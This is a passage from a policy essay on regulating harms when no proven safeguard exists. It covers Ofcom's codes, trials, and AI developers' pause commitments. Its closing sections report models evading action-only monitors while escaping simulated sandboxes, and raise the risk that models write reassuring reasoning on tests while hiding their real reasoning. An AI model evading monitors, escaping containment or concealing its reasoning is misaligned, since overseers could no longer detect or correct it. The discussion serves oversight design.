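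Dickinson disagrees with both and would leave most of this to general law and the courts. He argues that early laws on new technology can lock in early designs and become too cumbersome to update. He may be partly right, since the EU code already refers to tests that models are learning to recognise. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and a developer could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

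The remaining dispute is about substantive rules, such as limits on what a developer may train or release. Even Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing these rules, although they do not think it always does. Process rules will not settle whether to impose substantive ones if the risk is serious and the reports show only that nobody knows how to reduce it.

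## What can a code require when no tested mitigation exists?

Ofcom's Register of Risks describes how features of online services contribute to illegal harm, but Ofcom's codes recommend no measures for some of those features. The Online Safety Act Network's *Annex A* compared the first draft of the register with the draft codes that Ofcom published alongside it in November 2023. The table shows some of the results.

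| Feature | Kinds of illegal harm linked to it, out of 15 | Preventive measures in the draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Livestreaming and live audio | 9 | None |
| User groups | 9 | None |
| Encrypted messaging | 10 | None |
| Recommendation feeds | 11 | None, though some platforms would collect safety metrics when testing changes |
| Direct messaging | 15 | User controls, and safer default settings for children on some services |

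The Network did not count removing illegal content as prevention, because someone may already have seen it. Some gaps exist for legal reasons. For example, the law does not allow Ofcom to recommend software that analyses private messages. Ofcom has closed some gaps since 2023, including for children's feeds.

In 2026 Ofcom updated its risk documents to cover two new priority offences, on serious self-harm and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images), without consulting on new measures for either. Livestreaming still lacks the limits on interaction that Ofcom proposed in 2025. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026), published in September, examines how the design of these services influences users and is meant to support future codes.

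A provider can therefore take every applicable measure and still have a large residual risk. It should consider its risk assessment when it writes its content policies, but under the safe harbour it does not have to reduce that risk further.

### Test, respond, measure

The Online Safety Act Network proposed to fill the gap with a general measure. Woods and Walsh, in *Protection of Children Consultation*, set out its wording for the Network in July 2024. It has three parts:

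- **Product testing:** a provider tests features and algorithms while designing them, to find out whether they are likely to contribute to harm, and uses the results in its risk assessment.
- **Mitigation:** it responds to the risks it has identified. It can add tools or moderation, redesign the feature, limit access to it or, if the risk is severe enough, withdraw it. It records its decisions.
- **Measurement:** it develops metrics to find out whether the response worked, and updates its risk assessment accordingly.

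Under this measure, the hypothetical video platform would have to test whether its feed leads young dieters to clips promoting eating disorders. If the feed did, the platform could rank those clips lower, stop personalising the feed for under-18s or try something else. It would then have to measure the effect. Ofcom would not need to know in advance which change works.

Woods and Walsh accept that a provider's response may fail, as long as the provider notices and adapts. They suggest that a provider should need only an arguable case, not existing evidence, that its response is appropriate. The Online Safety Act Network had described an earlier version of this proposal as a stop-gap that would produce some of the evidence Ofcom lacked. If it did, codes would be less limited to current practice, because firms would have to try measures that nobody had tried.

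Ofcom rejected the idea in December 2024. It said it could recommend only measures whose impact it had assessed, and could not assess a measure without knowing what a provider would have to do to comply. It thought limiting the measure to proportionate steps would not help, because providers still could not tell what they had to do to qualify for the safe harbour.

### What the Act allows

The Network's proposal closely follows a duty Parliament has already imposed. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires platforms to take proportionate measures to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks of harm identified in their own assessments. But under section 49, a platform that takes the measures in the code is treated as having met that duty. The proposal would write the duty into the code as well.

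Ofcom's legal objection is also less absolute than it sounds. Under Schedule 4, *Codes of practice under section 41* (2024), Ofcom must "have regard to" the principles that measures be clear, detailed, proportionate and feasible. The same schedule uses firmer language elsewhere, saying that Ofcom "must ensure" its measures are compatible with objectives that include designing algorithms and features to protect users from harm. Its codes must also include measures on design, and Ofcom can include a measure on proactive technology only if it is satisfied that the technology's use is proportionate. Parliament could have made clarity an equally strict condition for every measure.

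Ofcom's objection was also partly to a stronger proposal than the Network's. It objected to a measure telling providers to remove all risks, which demands more than the Network's proposal that they respond to risks.

Ofcom's argument about the safe harbour is much stronger. If a code told providers to take appropriate steps against every risk, a provider would qualify for the safe harbour only by doing what the general duty already requires. The provider would gain no certainty, and Ofcom would have to judge each case separately. Schedule 4 also requires Ofcom to take free expression and privacy into account when designing measures, and to include safeguards where appropriate. Ofcom would find it hard to write safeguards without knowing what changes a provider would make. For example, a platform might respond to a risk of suicide content by blocking people who discuss their recovery.

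These objections apply mainly to the mitigation part of the proposal. Ofcom could estimate what product testing and measurement would cost, and it already recommends safety metrics for some tests of feeds. Its crisis measures, which took effect on 2 November 2026 according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, go further by recommending that certain platforms write their own crisis plans. The required contents include warning indicators, monitoring and an escalation procedure (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Ofcom assessed this measure even though it cannot know how each platform will respond to each crisis.

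Ofcom could therefore probably recommend the testing and measurement parts under the current Act. Parliament could deal with the rest by narrowing section 49 so that the safe harbour covered only the risks a code's measures address. A platform that took the grooming measures would then be treated as meeting its duty on grooming, but would still have a general duty to address the risks of livestreaming.

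Either version depends on providers identifying their risks honestly, because a provider that finds fewer risks would have fewer to address. Early assessments were not encouraging. Slaughter and May report that 69 of the 104 Ofcom reviewed did not name the person responsible for them.

### Precaution with a review date

Campaigners also wanted Ofcom to use the precautionary principle. The British government has had its own version since 2002, written by a committee of officials called the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA). It applies when there is both good reason to believe that something may cause harm and too much uncertainty in the evidence to assess the risk confidently enough to make a decision.

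Under ILGRA's version of the precautionary principle, officials construct credible scenarios of what could go wrong, then use ordinary methods of risk assessment to choose a proportionate response, which need not be a ban. The burden of proof moves towards whoever creates the hazard, who should at least supply the information needed for a decision. Officials must review the decision as evidence arrives.

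Britain had taken a similar approach to mobile phones. In 2000 an expert group found no clear evidence that phones damaged health but could not rule it out. It recommended more research and discouraging children from making non-essential calls. Government and industry funded a programme, overseen by independent scientists, which reported in 2014 that it had found no evidence of harm from the phones' radio waves. The precaution had imposed little burden, and the research made it possible to reconsider the advice.

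The precautionary principle gives a regulator a reason to act but does not identify a remedy that works. An untested safety measure can also cause harm, so precaution is easiest to justify when the measure imposes little burden and can be reversed. Switching off autoplay for children meets both conditions, at least for users. Scanning everyone's posts with unproven software is harder to defend on these grounds.

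### Standards that no product meets

A regulator that does not know what works can set a target for the result and let firms work out how to reach it. It needs a measurement that improves only when people become safer, which rules out figures like the proactive removal rate. For the feed, it could use the share of under-18s who see clips promoting eating disorders in a given week. If that share fell from 20 to 15 per cent, two random samples of 1,000 teenagers each would usually be enough to show that the change was not chance. The regulator would need the platform's help to draw the samples, and independent reviewers to classify the clips.

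A technology-forcing standard sets a target that no existing product meets. The best-known example is the American Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars' exhausts by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by 1976. Companies faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that did not comply.

Congress had reason to doubt what the industry said was possible. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting the conspiracy. Honda then departed from the industry's position, much as S.C. Johnson did on aerosols. By early 1973, tests had shown that Honda's new engine could meet the 1975 limits.

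The law allowed a one-year delay if a company had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. The EPA refused to grant one in 1972, but a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately supported its prediction that the industry could comply. The EPA granted the delay in 1973 and set interim limits, and more postponements followed.

| Pollutant | Original deadline (model year) | What happened |
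|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | Original limit applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | Original limit applied from 1981, with some temporary waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Congress relaxed the limit in 1977; the original level did not apply until the mid-1990s |

Despite the delays, most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, because carmakers needed them to meet even the interim limits. A code based on industry practice in 1970 would not have required them.

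Ofcom would find it hard to copy this approach. Under Schedule 4, it must consider whether measures are technically feasible, so Parliament would probably have to set any target that no platform can yet meet. Congress could also define success in grams of pollutant per mile on a standard test, while online safety has no equivalent test for most harms.

### Trials as a condition

A regulator can also require firms to find out whether a remedy works. American health officials did something similar in the 1990s, when surgeons were removing damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema without knowing which patients benefited. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for the operation only if patients joined a randomised trial.

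The trial assigned 1,218 patients to surgery or to medical treatment alone. In one high-risk group, 16 per cent of those who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those who had medical treatment alone. Surgery did not help patients live longer overall, but it did help those who had disease mainly in the upper lungs and could do little exercise. Medicare then began paying for the operation for patients likely to benefit.

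A code could require large platforms to run trials in the same way, with the outcome to be measured, the length and the result that would trigger adoption fixed in advance. Australia's requirement that storage services invest in better detection is a step towards this, but Ofcom's measure on safety metrics does not go as far.

A trial also delays protection for most users. Suppose a harm affects 1,000 people a month on a platform. An untried change has a 50 per cent chance of halving the harm, a 40 per cent chance of having no effect and a 10 per cent chance of increasing it by a fifth. On average, the change would prevent 230 cases a month (0.5 × 500 − 0.1 × 200).

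The regulator could require the change for everyone now, or first require a three-month trial on a random 10 per cent of users and keep the change only if it works. Over its three months, the trial would prevent 69 cases on average (10 per cent of 230 a month). After that, this approach would prevent an average of 250 cases a month (0.5 × 500), because the regulator would have dropped the change if it was useless or harmful. The regulator could also require the change for 90 per cent of users at once and use the other 10 per cent as a comparison group for three months.

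| Average cases prevented after | Required for everyone now | Trial on 10%, then adopt if it works | Given to 90%, then keep if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,760 | 2,319 | 2,871 |
| 3 years | 8,280 | 8,319 | 8,871 |
| 5 years | 13,800 | 14,319 | 14,871 |

For about the first 34 months, requiring the change now prevents more cases in total than running the small trial. The trial prevents 621 fewer cases over the first three months and 20 more each month after that, so it takes another 31 months to make up the difference.

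This comparison assumes that the change has no drawbacks. If its drawbacks were as bad as 50 extra cases a month, the small trial would do better after about 14 months, because the regulator would avoid imposing a change that does not work on everyone. The comparison also assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that the regulator learns nothing from requiring the change for everyone. The last assumption is often nearly true, because nobody is left without the change to compare with. If the regulator instead kept 10 per cent of users as a comparison group, it could learn just as much as from the small trial while protecting most users, and this approach would do better than the universal rule after about six and a half months.

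But if the change were harmful, giving it to 90 per cent of users would cause 540 extra cases in three months, while the small trial would cause 60. When the harm is suicide or sexual abuse, a regulator may reasonably prefer the small trial even though it prevents fewer cases on average.

Slow rule-making can matter more than the choice of trial. If the regulator took a further year to write the rule, and nobody had the change in the meantime, running the small trial first would take more than 15 years to catch up with requiring the change now. Ofcom took nearly 17 months from its June 2025 consultation to its November 2026 decisions. Ofcom could avoid most of this delay by consulting once on a measure that covers both the trial and what platforms must do if the trial succeeds.

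### Keeping under-16s off social media

On 15 June 2026, the British government announced that it would restrict who can use the product. *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026), by Ofcom's online safety director, summarises the plans for providers. Social media companies will be barred from serving under-16s. Other services, including games, will have to keep under-16s away from harmful functions, and 16- and 17-year-olds will have restrictions by default. Under-18s will lose access to AI chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content. The government expects some of the rules to take effect from spring 2027.

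Ministers could not order Ofcom to put these restrictions in its codes, because section 44 of the Online Safety Act lets them direct Ofcom to change a draft for certain reasons, but not to include a particular measure. Parliament provided another route in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* records that the House of Lords had accepted the final amendments the day before.

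A government can justify an age limit without knowing which feature causes harm or how to make it safer. But it needs reason to think that children are better off without the whole service, including the friendships and support they find there, and it needs age checks that work. Ofcom planned to assess how well age checks work at 16, and some children may already be getting past the existing ones.

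Australia has had a similar ban since December 2025. Its regulator announced the following month that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure shows that companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts or whether those who stayed away were better off.

A ban can also make safer designs harder to develop. A platform cannot A/B test a new feed on 14-year-olds it is not allowed to serve, and it has less reason to design for those who get in anyway. When these children turn 16, they may get the same feed with somewhat stricter settings. Griffiths therefore had good reason to remind providers that their existing duties to protect children still apply.

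Researchers could at least study the ban's effects by comparing children just under 16 with those just over, who are otherwise very similar, before and after the rules take effect. The government would need to arrange surveys before spring 2027 to have a baseline.

### Deciding that an AI risk is acceptable

The trial calculation works when a harm affects many people separately and a regulator can stop it. It helps little with an AI model that might cause one irreversible disaster, because a trial on 10 per cent of users could itself cause the disaster.

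The EU's code of practice for AI deals with this by requiring developers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model. A developer defines risk tiers in advance, usually by what a model can do, then tests the model and assesses its safeguards. It must leave a safety margin for errors in both assessments. For example, if a model became too dangerous at 50 points on a test that could understate its ability by 10 points, the developer should treat 40 as the limit.

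If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards and reassessing the model, restricting its release, or not releasing it. Signatories also promise not to continue developing or using a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, so they must stop if no mitigation exists for an unacceptable risk.

This is close to the duty that the Online Safety Act Network wanted for platforms, which included withdrawing a dangerous feature. The EU code can be this open-ended partly because it covers only a few developers, and the AI Office can question each one. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in finding that it meets them.

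Developers have made similar promises outside the code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. This may be true, but after the change the company can no longer be counted on to stop when it lacks a safeguard.

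OpenAI has shown that a pause is practical, at least for a short time. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. After the internet-access incident of 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume. Both pauses followed problems it had noticed, so they do not show that it would stop over a danger that had only been forecast.

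Amodei's plan for legislation would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Regulators could require a fixed wait without knowing the right safeguard, and if it applied to every developer, none would fall behind by complying. But the wait would achieve little unless outsiders could test the model during that time and the government could extend the wait if the results were bad.

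### A safeguard that is getting weaker

Regulators usually write codes on the assumption that a safeguard that works today will still work next year. That may not hold for the safeguard of reading a model's written reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models increasingly work without writing their reasoning out.

The institute also tested a monitor that could see only what models did. The institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them, and recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones. The models were following instructions, so the test shows what they can do rather than what they would choose to do.

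Suppose a monitor catches 95 of every 100 escape attempts by one model and 80 of every 100 by its successor. The developer can truthfully report that it monitors all use of both models, even though the monitor now misses 20 of every 100 attempts instead of five.

A regulator could set a minimum catch rate for monitoring and have outsiders measure it for each new model. If a model fell below the minimum, the developer would have to restrict it, for example by cutting its internet access or the number of staff who can use it, until monitoring improved or another safeguard made up for the shortfall. The regulator could write this rule without knowing what the other safeguard would be, and developers would have a reason to invent one.

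The test would also need protection, because if developers trained models to do well on it, a model might learn to write reassuring reasoning during tests and leave out its real reasoning. Evaluators would have to keep some tests secret and change their tests often. They could also give a model tasks too hard to solve without written reasoning, but the institute's findings suggest such tasks are becoming harder to find.
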